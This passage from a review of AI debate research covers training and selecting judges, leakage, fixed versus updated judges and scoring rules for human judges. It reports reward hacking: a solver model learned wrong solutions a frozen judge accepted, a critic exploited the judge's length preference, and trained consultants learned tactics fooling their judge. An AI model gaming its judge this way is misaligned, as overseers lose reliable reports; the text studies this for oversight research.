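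Khan and colleagues therefore removed the judge's final message from each transcript before fine-tuning. They kept the judge's earlier messages, which can also reveal the judge's opinion. For example, a judge who keeps asking one debater to explain a weak point has shown some doubt about that side.

An experimenter can measure the remaining leakage by training a model on only the human judge's messages. If it predicts the right answer better than a blind judge, the messages contain hints. The experimenter can also test the finished judge on the same debates with and without those messages. A large fall in accuracy without them suggests that the judge depended on them. However, some of the fall could have a cause other than leakage, because the debaters' replies make less sense without the questions they answer.

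Targets that include a human credence create a subtler leak. The human judges also chose when to stop, presumably when they felt sure or saw no hope of learning more. Transcript length may therefore indicate how confident the judge was, though not which side is right. A model that learned this pattern would be poorly calibrated on debates with a fixed number of rounds. Testing its calibration on transcripts cut to the same length would show whether it had learned the pattern.

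### New debaters and new subjects

A judge trained on one set of debaters may misjudge others. Arnesen and colleagues saw possible signs of this with a judge trained on sessions where the consultant was either a person or GPT-4-Turbo. The new consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. At first, the judge sided with them in only 36% of sessions, though they were right in half. The team suspects that the new consultants were either less skilled or too unfamiliar in style.

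The same problem can distort studies of debater skill. George and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with the strength of the debaters. A commenter on their post pointed out that the judge had trained on GPT-4o debates and so was less familiar with speeches by weaker debaters, which might by itself explain its lower accuracy. The team replied that the debaters' ranking stayed about the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge for each debater should produce roughly the same graph. Because the ranking is based on who wins rather than how often the judge is right, only training the separate judges would settle the question.

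Comparing a trained judge with an untrained one from a different model can also show whether debaters have adapted to the trained judge's peculiarities. Arnesen and colleagues showed speeches from different stages of training to an untrained GPT-4o. In debates, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on which versions of the debater were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Some of what the consultants learned evidently worked on the judge they trained against but not on GPT-4o.

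Transfer to new subjects matters most if debate will be used where nobody has the answers. The judges in the table's four experiments learned from stories in QuALITY and were tested on more stories. George and colleagues trained and tested on the same mixture of exam subjects. In 2023, Anthropic proposed a stricter test, in which researchers would train the judge and the debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and keep training the debaters on a task the judge has never seen. The researchers would also know the answers to this task, but would use them only to check whether the judge becomes reliable as the arguments improve. Anthropic said it could not run this test without more tasks, and called the shortage of tasks and data the biggest obstacle to better results.

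### Fixed and updated judges

One reason to keep the judge fixed is that updating it requires gold labels or new human verdicts, and a developer who had gold labels for every question could train the model on them directly. A fixed judge also makes results easier to interpret, because any change in accuracy must come from the debaters. The risk is judge hacking, in which the debaters keep learning to exploit mistakes that the judge cannot correct.

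The accuracy of Arnesen and colleagues' fixed judge rose as the debaters improved, even though it never trained on those debaters' speeches. But this is a mild test for a method meant to supervise models stronger than the judge. The debaters went through only two rounds of training and were far smaller than the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, so their only advantage over it was access to the story.

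*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* put a fixed judge under more pressure in 2026. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rewarded a stronger model for its mathematics solutions. The researchers did not use the correct answers in training, but kept them to measure the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{rejected} \times \text{right} \times \text{wrong}}}$$

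Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. The four totals under the square root are the numbers of accepted, rejected, right and wrong solutions. The value is 1 if every verdict is correct and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Like macro-F1, it is low for a judge that accepts nearly everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 72 of these and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 77%, but its MCC is only 0.26.

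When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising and its MCC declined steadily. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Someone without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward and concluded that training was going well.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. A fixed judge can therefore stay reliable for longer if an opponent points out errors, but this depended on a word limit for the critic. Without the limit, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long speeches, and the team reported in its summary that accuracy collapsed.

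A rise in the solver's accuracy is not enough to show that the judge's verdicts are still sound, because the solver can improve while the judge gets worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a concurrent 2026 study in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with false objections.

The Google DeepMind team doubts that any fixed judge is safe by itself. It hypothesises that a model trained strongly against a fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is, will find and exploit the source's flaws unless something else prevents this. But the team does not propose to retrain the judge during a run. Although it mentions updating the reward model as training proceeds, it expects debate to work better as models grow more capable, because the critic improves along with the solver. It did not compare the two methods. For later work, it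 suggests different debate rules, better instructions for the judge and stronger judges. It also expects each generation of models to judge the training of the next, so the judge would change between runs but stay fixed within each one.

Other projects train the judge as well. In Anthropic's 2023 plan, the judge and the debaters learn together until the judge moves to a new task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its frozen judge with work by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), who fine-tune the weaker supervisor on material from strong debaters. None of these projects settles whether an updated judge can keep pace with the debaters. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues still described preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

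Fine-tuning can at least repair known weaknesses. NYU's Alignment Research Group found that adding stock phrases with no argument in them to the wrong side's speeches raised the error rate of an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge by 10 percentage points. The phrases had no effect on the judge after fine-tuning. But the group had chosen these phrases in advance, while a debater in training would switch to other tactics that still fooled the judge.

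Without gold labels, developers could periodically collect human verdicts on a sample of new debates and retrain the judge on them. This would help only as long as people can still recognize the misleading speeches that fool the judge. The sample might not have to be large. When the Google DeepMind team trained a model on a fifth of its problems, the model's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The team's explanation is that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, checking the judge throughout training on a small set of problems with known answers could show early that it is failing on the rest.

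## Selecting and training human judges

Experimenters can get better human judges by recruiting more capable people, giving them practice, or both. Khan and colleagues gave paid annotators some practice and then dropped the weakest. Michael and colleagues recruited experienced debaters and gave them feedback for months. Liu and colleagues recruited members of the public, who each judged a single debate after one short practice round.

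### From 30 recruits to 21

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds workers by referral. Pareto screened recruits for fluent English and good reasoning. In the first week, each person answered 24 questions, six for each version of debate and consultancy, and saw the correct answer after every verdict. In the second week, they answered another 24 without seeing the answers.

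The training questions came from the easy part of QuALITY and were about articles from the magazine *Slate*. The second week's questions came from the hard part and were about science-fiction stories, like those in the main experiment. The team wanted to know whether oversight can carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without known answers, so the annotators never saw the answer to a hard question.

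After the second week, the team removed judges who ranked in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and those whose written explanations it had rated as low quality. This left 21 people.

These 21 judges then practised much more before the main test, giving 2,362 verdicts over five weeks, or more than 110 each on average, while the team tried out different debaters, prompts and word limits. They also did some calibration training. Their accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, but the questions and debaters kept changing, so we can't tell from this whether they improved with practice.

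### Choosing judges without an answer key

The team knew the answers to the 24 hard questions but did not use them to choose judges. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so a developer using it in practice could not select judges by their accuracy. An experiment that did so would overstate how well debate works. Developers can measure agreement and the quality of explanations without knowing the answers.

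When Khan and colleagues later checked accuracy, it ranked the workers much as agreement had. But this depends on the group usually being right. Suppose the consensus is right with probability *c*, a judge is right with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

| How often the consensus is right | Agreement of a judge who is right 90% of the time | Agreement of a judge who is right 70% of the time |
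|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 42% |

In the last row, the weaker judge agrees with the group more often, so selecting judges by agreement would keep the wrong person. Some questions do mislead most people. In one of the detective stories Liu and colleagues used, only 29% of the judges who explained their verdicts had picked the real culprit.

A test of 24 questions is also short. A judge whose true accuracy is 80% will often score 8 points higher or lower by luck, so chance probably influenced who stayed. Khan and colleagues do not report how accurate the nine rejected workers were, so readers cannot calculate how much the selection helped.

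### Debaters as judges

The 12 debate-team members in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were undergraduates with at least a year of competitive experience. Of the other seven participants, six belonged to the research team, and three of these had also debated competitively. The seventh was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

Six of the judges therefore knew what the researchers hoped to find. They had not read the stories they judged, so they could not simply give the right answers, but they may have tried harder under one protocol than the other.

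After every session, the judge saw the correct answer and filled in a form, explaining why they had been right or wrong and rating the soundness of their own reasoning from 1 to 5. The debaters rated the judge's reasoning too. The researchers gave this feedback because they could collect only a limited number of debates and wanted to see how debate works when everyone does it as well as possible. They note that a system in real use may have no such feedback.

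At the group's regular meetings, the participants mostly talked about consultancies and about GPT-4, because they were already used to judging debates between people. Their advice to judges included the following:

- Ask the consultant to extend a quotation, and give its line numbers.
- Describe how the other answer could be true, and see whether the consultant can find evidence against it.
- Don't trust debaters just because they respond to your questions.
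- Ask for long quotations from the beginning and end of the story.

The judge in the consultancy about "The Cool War" tried the last of these without success.

Consultants got advice at the same meetings. When a judge asks for evidence for the other answer, a dishonest consultant can say the story contains none, or act cooperatively to calm a suspicious judge. Judges and consultants were learning at the same time, so a change in accuracy over the months would not show what the judges had gained from training.

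### How much judges differ

The two best judges in this group were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time.

Luck explains some of this. Participants judged about eight human debates each on average, and a judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get all eight right about a quarter of the time. The top two judges averaged 18 debates each. A judge with 84% accuracy would get 18 in a row right only 4% of the time, though one or two among 19 judges might do it.

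Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from the judges. For a verdict that is correct with probability *p*, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{average for the protocol} + \text{the judge's skill}$$

Their rounded estimates correspond to the accuracies below. The weaker and stronger judges are one standard deviation below and above the average, so about two thirds of judges should fall between them.

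| Protocol | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The figures for GPT-4 consultancies are the least certain because there were only 76 sessions, or four per judge. Still, judges seem to differ more in consultancies than in debates. Khan and colleagues found the same with their 21 annotators, who differed widely in how well they resisted a consultant defending the wrong answer. When the consultant defended the right answer, the annotators differed about as little as in debates.

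A likely reason is that a judge in a consultancy has to find the flaws in a false argument alone, whereas in a debate the opponent points out many of them. Of the 16 annotators who answered the survey, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies.

If so, choosing good judges matters more for consultancy than for debate. According to the model, identifying the weakest 30% of judges without error and removing them would raise average accuracy in sessions with human experts from about 86% to 88% in debates, but from 75% to 81% in consultancies. Strict selection could therefore reduce debate's lead.

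### Mistakes that judges make

Both teams blamed some wrong verdicts on the judges, as well as on the debaters' poor choice of quotations. The percentages below are shares of wrong verdicts, and they overlap because a verdict can have more than one cause. The table leaves out cases where the judge stopped too early or could not get evidence from a consultant.

| Judge's error | Michael and colleagues: debates | Michael and colleagues: consultancies | Khan and colleagues: debates | Khan and colleagues: consultancies |
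|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Relied on a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| Misread the question | 17% | 4% | – | – |
| Decided on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% | – | – |
| Was swayed by rhetoric and style | 8% | 8% | – | – |
| Believed a consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | – | – | 14% |
| Made an invalid leap of logic | – | – | 2% | 4% |
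| Selected the wrong answer by accident | – | – | 4% | 3% |

The percentages for Michael and colleagues correspond to only 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so the 38% in the first row is nine debates.

False intuition caused a much larger share of their errors than of those in Khan and colleagues' study. Human debaters may have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at guessing what a judge would find plausible. But the two teams also defined this error slightly differently. One counted cases where the dishonest debater appealed to a judge's intuition, while the other counted any reliance on a wrong intuition.

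Inattention seems the easiest of these errors to correct through training, but the gain would be modest. If every inattentive judge had decided correctly, accuracy in debates would have risen from 84% to about 90% in the 2023 experiment and from 88% to about 91% in the 2024 one. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of these debates had other problems, such as an honest debater who left out good evidence.

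### Inexperienced judges and detective stories

The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment of October 2026 had far less preparation. The researchers took their four detective stories from the True Detective dataset and avoided serious crimes. To make it hard to choose between the culprit and the innocent suspect, they picked the innocent person whom readers of the original mystery most often suspected.

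Each debate had six speeches, three per side. The debaters began by describing the scene without accusing anyone, then made their accusations, and finally answered each other. They could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any. The judge read the speeches but not the story.

For each story, the researchers produced one ordinary debate and 16 versions in which one side tried to exploit a bias. They wrote two versions for each of four techniques on each side. This made 68 debates across all the stories.

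| Technique | What changed in the speeches | Shift towards the rewritten side (95% interval) | Judges who later identified the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | They kept returning to facts from the opening | 9.2 points (−2.4 to 20.4) | 8% |
| Fallacies | They relied on a flaw in reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 points (−3.9 to 18.0) | 8% |
| Jargon | They used legal, forensic or technical language | 7.2 points (−3.9 to 17.8) | 8% |
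| Length | They used more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) | 21% |

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They had to be fluent in English and have a perfect approval record from earlier studies. They lived in 35 countries and were 32 years old on average. Before the main debate, everyone judged the same four-speech practice debate, saw the right answer and read an explanation of how to compare the two sides.

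Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded 29 for reading implausibly fast and two for failing a simple question about the story. The other 369 each judged one debate, with about five people for each rewritten version and 18 for each ordinary debate.

The paper does not state overall accuracy, but its breakdowns imply that 190 of the 369 judges (51.5%) identified the culprit, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was the same in the ordinary and the rewritten debates, but the techniques could still be harmful. Half of them supported the true accusation and half the false one, so their effects on accuracy largely cancelled out.

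We can't attribute the low score to the judges' inexperience, because the debates were difficult. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the four ordinary debates, and only 13 of their 24 verdicts were right.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges did better when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when that debater spoke second (41%). They interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the debater with the true accusation spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the second pair may have been harder for people. Running each debate again with the speakers reversed would separate the two explanations.

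### Experience did not help

Participants rated their own experience of judging debates, taking part in debates and solving mysteries. None of these predicted higher accuracy. People who said they knew mystery puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The researchers ran eight such tests, comparing four kinds of experience with two outcomes, so there was about a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear significant by luck.

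Familiarity with the bias in the debate also had no estimated effect on how likely people were to follow it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). However, the questionnaire asked how familiar people were with identifying biases and rhetoric in general, and people may be poor judges of their own familiarity. A short test of whether they could recognise a fallacy would have been a better measure.

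Most judges could not tell when a debate contained one of the techniques. They reported noticing bias in 55% of the rewritten debates and in 49% of the ordinary ones, which had none. Only 30% could say which side had used the technique.

Judges who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it less often than the others, 48% of the time compared with 63%. This might mean that spotting bias helps people resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

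Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique were also no more accurate about the culprit, with 52% correct compared with 51%. That side was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it misled judges as often as it helped them. Judges who learn to spot manipulation therefore still have to weigh the evidence behind it.

The judges' explanations gave a more promising result. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of this difference comes from one story, in which a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels that leave marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with only 2 of the 13 who relied on which suspect had the opportunity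 to take the necklace. Many of those 13 had focused on the colonel's pockets.

In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, 63% to 76%. In the remaining two stories, almost no judges relied on it. So a rule to look for physical evidence might help only when a story contains a decisive physical clue. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that prompt judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they did not test any.

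### Testing whether training works

None of these three experiments randomly assigned judges to training or no training. Khan and colleagues trained every recruit before selecting the best, Michael and colleagues gave feedback to everyone, and Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same practice round. Comparing the experiments doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because they also used different stories, debaters and rules.

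The evidence for selection is slightly better. It shows that ranking judges by agreement can work about as well as ranking them by accuracy when most of the group is usually right. It does not show how much more accurate a selected group is than the original recruits. An experimenter could measure this by keeping the rejected judges and having them judge the same new debates as the selected ones.

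An experiment about the size of existing ones could test whether training improves judges' accuracy. After an initial skills test, half the recruits would practise on debates with the answers shown, and the other half would spend the same time judging without feedback. Both groups would then judge new debates. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 84% to 90% would take about 490 verdicts per group, or somewhat more if each judge gave many of them. The main test in Khan and colleagues' experiment had 953 verdicts in total.

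Some of the new debates should use techniques the judges never saw in practice. Feedback on ordinary debates may teach judges to trust signs such as a confident reply or a long quotation, and a debater trained to win could learn to imitate those signs.

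## Scoring rules, payment and calibration training for human judges

Many debate experiments ask human judges for a probability as well as a verdict. The probability is useful only if judges report what they believe, and ordinary pay does not reward them for doing so.

A judge on a flat hourly wage earns the same for reporting 55%, 70% or 95%. A bonus for correct answers doesn't reward accurate probabilities either, because the answer with the higher probability counts as the judge's choice. A judge who leans towards A earns the same bonus for any report above 50%.

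Paying in proportion to the probability on the right answer might seem to solve this, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a judge believes that A is right with probability *p* and reports *r*. The judge earns *r* dollars if A is right and 1 − *r* dollars if B is right, so the expected payment is

$$pr + (1-p)(1-r) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,r$$

If *p* is above one half, the expected payment grows with *r*. A judge who is 70% sure can expect 58 cents from an honest report and 70 cents from claiming to be certain.

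### Two rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a judge's report and the right answer into a score. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that the rule is proper if a truthful report gives the best expected payoff. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score for a report *r* is

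$$E(r) = p\log r + (1-p)\log(1-r)$$

With natural logarithms, its slope is

$$E'(r) = \frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r} = \frac{p-r}{r(1-r)}$$

The slope is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above it, so the expected score is highest only when the judge reports their true belief. The rule is therefore strictly proper.

The quadratic rule gives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if A is right and 1 − *r*² if B is right. This is one minus the squared error that the Brier score averages, so here higher is better. The expected score simplifies to

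$$E(r) = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *p*. A judge who misreports loses, on average, the square of the difference between the report and the belief.

### What an exaggeration costs

Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. The table compares an honest report with two dishonest ones, using logarithms to base 2.

| Report | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Expected log score | Quadratic score if right | Quadratic score if wrong | Expected quadratic score |
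|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 | 0.910 | 0.510 | 0.790 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −1.35 | 0.998 | 0.098 | 0.728 |

Under the quadratic rule, a judge who is 70% confident in an answer but reports 95% lowers their expected score by 0.0625 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perfect score is worth a dollar, that is an expected loss of about six cents. Reporting 80% instead would lose them one cent on average.

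The logarithmic rule is harsher on the exaggeration. Because the two rules' scales are not directly comparable, it is fairer to compare the loss from the exaggeration with what the judge gains by reporting an honest 70% instead of a noncommittal 50%. The loss is about 1.6 times that gain under the quadratic rule and 3.9 times under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule also has no lower limit, so a judge who puts 100% on a wrong answer scores minus infinity.

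Under both rules, the judge who exaggerates gets a better score when the answer is right, which happens seven times in ten, and a worse score the other three times. A judge who tries to learn the rule from individual scores could easily conclude that exaggerating is the better strategy.

### Bonuses on a seven-point slider

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a table of bonuses instead of a formula. Their judges saw arguments and counter-arguments about QuALITY questions and, unlike judges in a hidden-information setting, could also look at the story for a limited time. They answered with a slider that had three degrees of confidence for each answer and a position in the middle for abstaining. The team used two payment schemes, one after the other:

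| Slider position | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Completely confident, right | +$0.60 | +$0.45 |
| Moderately confident, right | +$0.45 | +$0.40 |
| Slightly confident, right | +$0.30 | +$0.35 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |
| Slightly confident, wrong | −$0.05 | −$0.17 |
| Moderately confident, wrong | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Completely confident, wrong | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |

The best position depends on the probability *p* that the judge's preferred answer is right. Under the first scheme, the expected bonuses in dollars are

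$$\begin{aligned}
\text{abstain:}\quad & 0.15\\
\text{slightly confident:}\quad & 0.30p - 0.05(1-p) = 0.35p - 0.05\\
\text{moderately confident:}\quad & 0.45p - 0.30(1-p) = 0.75p - 0.30\\
\text{completely confident:}\quad & 0.60p - 0.60(1-p) = 1.20p - 0.60
\end{aligned}$$

Slight confidence beats abstaining when 0.35*p* is more than 0.20, which means when *p* is above 57%. Complete confidence beats moderate confidence when 0.45*p* is more than 0.30, or when *p* is above 67%. The same steps for the other positions and the second scheme give these ranges:

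| Best position | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Below 57% sure | Below 71% sure |
| Slightly confident | 57% to 62.5% | 71% to 76% |
| Moderately confident | 62.5% to 67% | 76% to 81% |
| Completely confident | Above 67% | Above 81% |

Parrish and colleagues give slightly higher thresholds. They say judges should abstain below 60% under the first scheme and 75% under the second, and should choose complete confidence from 70% and 85% respectively. They calculated the expected bonuses in steps of five percentage points, and their thresholds are the first steps at which each choice pays best.

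Both schemes reward honesty coarsely, because a judge does best by choosing the position whose range contains their true belief. Under the first scheme, the top position covers 67% to 100%, so researchers cannot use it to distinguish a judge who is certain from one who is 70% confident.

In the early rounds, judges reported more confidence than the team expected. The team paid them $5 each to fill in a survey, and 28 responded. Several wrote that they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The team then introduced the second scheme, reminded judges that abstaining was far better than a wrong answer, and assured them that abstaining often would not disqualify them.

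On judges' first judgment after reading the arguments, abstentions then rose from 6.8% to 26.1%, wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 13.3%, and right answers fell from 72.8% to 60.6%. Among the questions judges answered, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant.

If the questions were equally hard under both schemes, judges would have been right on about 64% of the extra questions on which they abstained, averaged across judgments with and without arguments. This fits the payments well, because judges should switch from answering to abstaining when they are between 57% and 71% sure. However, the change cannot be attributed to the bonuses alone, because the reminder and the reassurance came at the same time and the judges had also had more practice by then.

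### A logarithmic score and a leaderboard

Michael and colleagues scored the judge at the end of each session with the formula

$$S = \log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t$$

where *p*\* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge continued twice after the opening statements and finished with 99% on the right answer, for a score of about −0.11. If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, with 70% on the wrong answer, the score would have been −1.74.

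The charge for continuing discourages judges from prolonging a session until they have seen most of the story. The charge is already fixed when the judge submits a final probability, so the rule remains strictly proper. The team set the charge low enough that a judge who was 90% sure would benefit from another round if it raised their confidence to just 92%.

Before submitting, judges could see a bar graph of the score they would get for each answer if it were right. The team ranked judges by average score on a leaderboard and asked them to maximize that average. Debaters had separate leaderboards for arguing the right answer and the wrong answer. Pay was hourly and did not depend on scores or rankings.

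The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Judges in these consultancies were right 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping, which scores −1. The charge explains only part of this, since it deducts at most 0.20 over four rounds. Confident mistakes also lower the average. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6, which takes several good verdicts to offset.

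These averages illustrate the recommendation in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) to analyse results with the same scoring rule that motivated the participants. Measuring accuracy alone would not have shown how much overconfidence worsened the judges' scores.

A leaderboard also has a drawback, because the logarithmic rule rewards honesty in judges who want a high average score, but some may care more about their rank. Suppose two judges are both 70% sure of the same answer, and one reports 70% while the other reports 75%. On a single question, the bolder judge scores higher whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time. Over ten such questions, the answer has to be right at least eight times for the bolder judge to come out ahead, which has only a 38% chance of happening.

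Judges have less incentive to exaggerate their confidence as their records grow longer. The 19 participants in this experiment judged about 22 sessions each, so the incentive was probably weak for most of them. But a judge ranked near the bottom with few sessions left would have had little to lose by exaggerating.

The rule also applies only to the final probability, so it doesn't penalize judges for misreporting their beliefs to the debaters along the way. Michael and colleagues argue that judges have no reason to do this, but a judge who expected a debater to work harder when losing could pretend to be doubtful.

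### The score that judges misunderstood

Khan and colleagues paid their annotators $35 an hour for training, testing and the experiments. Judges reported their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. The platform did not accept 50%, so every judge had to favor one answer.

During training, the team showed judges an overall score based on the quadratic rule to encourage well-calibrated reports, which a proper rule should reward. Judges found the score confusing, and many believed they would score highest by reporting maximum confidence on every question.

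The judges' mistake is understandable, because they could hardly have discovered from their own scores that exaggerating was losing them points. The training questions were easy, so judges were probably right most of the time. A judge who is right 90% of the time but always reports 95% loses only 0.0025 points per question on the scale used above, and one who is right 80% of the time loses 0.0225. Luck alone would typically move the average over 24 training questions by about 0.07.

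After choosing its 21 judges, the team removed the score from the screen. It told them to aim for well-calibrated confidence and had everyone complete a calibration training game from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The game took one to two hours, and the team paid the normal rate for that time. In the main experiment, neither the judges' pay nor anything on their screens depended on the probabilities they gave.

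In the main test, the judges of debates were, if anything, underconfident. This doesn't show that the training game worked, because everyone played it, leaving no untrained group for comparison. The 95% limit could also make judges look underconfident, since someone who is certain and always right can still report only 95%.

### Showing people the rule can backfire

Economists have had similar trouble with the quadratic rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on students with a task where the honest answer was obvious. The experiment selected either a red or a blue urn at random, and the researchers told participants the probability that it was red. In the part of the task that the researchers focused on, participants only had to repeat this number. Their report set their chance of winning $8:

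| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

If the true probability is 80%, a judge who reports it honestly wins 84% of the time, and a judge who reports 70% wins 83% of the time. Misreporting by ten points therefore lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point.

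One group saw the chances of winning for each report as they moved a slider. Another group faced the same scoring rule but didn't see the chances. The researchers told both groups that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. The group that saw the chances gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the other group. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

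When participants could see the numbers, their false reports tended to move towards 50%. Some explained afterwards that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn was selected. Another group saw the numbers only gradually, through feedback after each round. In that group, the share of false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds.

Other elicitation methods have the same problem. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) tested the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method and found that participants made more false reports when they could see the incentives, because they misunderstood the incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

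The students made the opposite mistake from Khan and colleagues' annotators, who thought they should always report maximum confidence. The difference may come from what each group could see. The students could compare the outcomes of each report in advance, which made the guaranteed 75% stand out. The annotators saw an overall score after answering easy questions, on which high confidence usually scored well. In both cases, the penalty for misreporting was too small to correct the misunderstanding.

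For debate experiments, this suggests telling judges that an honest report is in their interest without showing them the numbers. Michael and colleagues showed judges the numbers in a bar graph, which may have influenced what they reported. But their rule has steeper penalties and no money depended on it, so the urn result may not carry over.

### Attitudes to risk

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports earn the highest average score, but judges may also care about risk. Suppose a judge is paid the quadratic score in dollars and is 70% sure of an answer. Reporting 50% pays 75 cents for certain. Reporting 70% pays 91 cents if the answer is right and 51 cents if it is wrong, for an average of 79 cents. A cautious judge may prefer the certain 75 cents and report less confidence than they have.

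*Identification of misreported beliefs* points out that scoring rules that pay money directly assume people are indifferent to risk. Danz and colleagues avoided this assumption by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, since cautious and bold people alike should want the best chance of winning. Yet many participants misreported their beliefs, and their attitudes to risk did not predict who would. Paying judges this way is therefore not enough if they misunderstand the rule.

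Both kinds of payment also rely on the judge not caring which answer is true. That is a reasonable assumption for a question about a science-fiction story, but it is less safe for the COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where a judge may give up a few cents for the satisfaction of backing their own side.

Some researchers prefer a method that participants can understand more easily than a quadratic rule. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) gives this as a reason for having participants state a probability and then choose whether to keep their bet on that report or exchange it for a simple gamble that pays off with the same probability.

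### Paying for effort

Payment can also affect how carefully judges read. An hourly wage removes the incentive to rush but doesn't reward concentration. Michael and colleagues suspect that their judges sometimes stopped too early because another round took time and effort, which the researchers had not considered when setting the charge.

The plain quadratic rule rewards effort poorly. A judge who reads nothing and reports 50% gets 0.75, while one who reads carefully and becomes 90% sure can expect 0.91. The difference was much larger in the first scheme that Parrish and colleagues used, which paid 15 cents for abstaining and an expected 48 cents to a judge who is 90% sure. An experimenter can widen the difference under the quadratic rule by subtracting a fixed amount from every score and scaling up the result. The rule remains proper, but some scores become negative, so judges may need a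 fixed fee to cover their losses.

Larger rewards may still not make judges more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the researchers repeated three experiments with human raters and added a bonus for accuracy:

| Condition | Without bonus | With bonus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance | 67.3% | 68.9% | 0.30 |
| AI assistance with search and evidence only | 73.3% | 72.4% | 0.75 |

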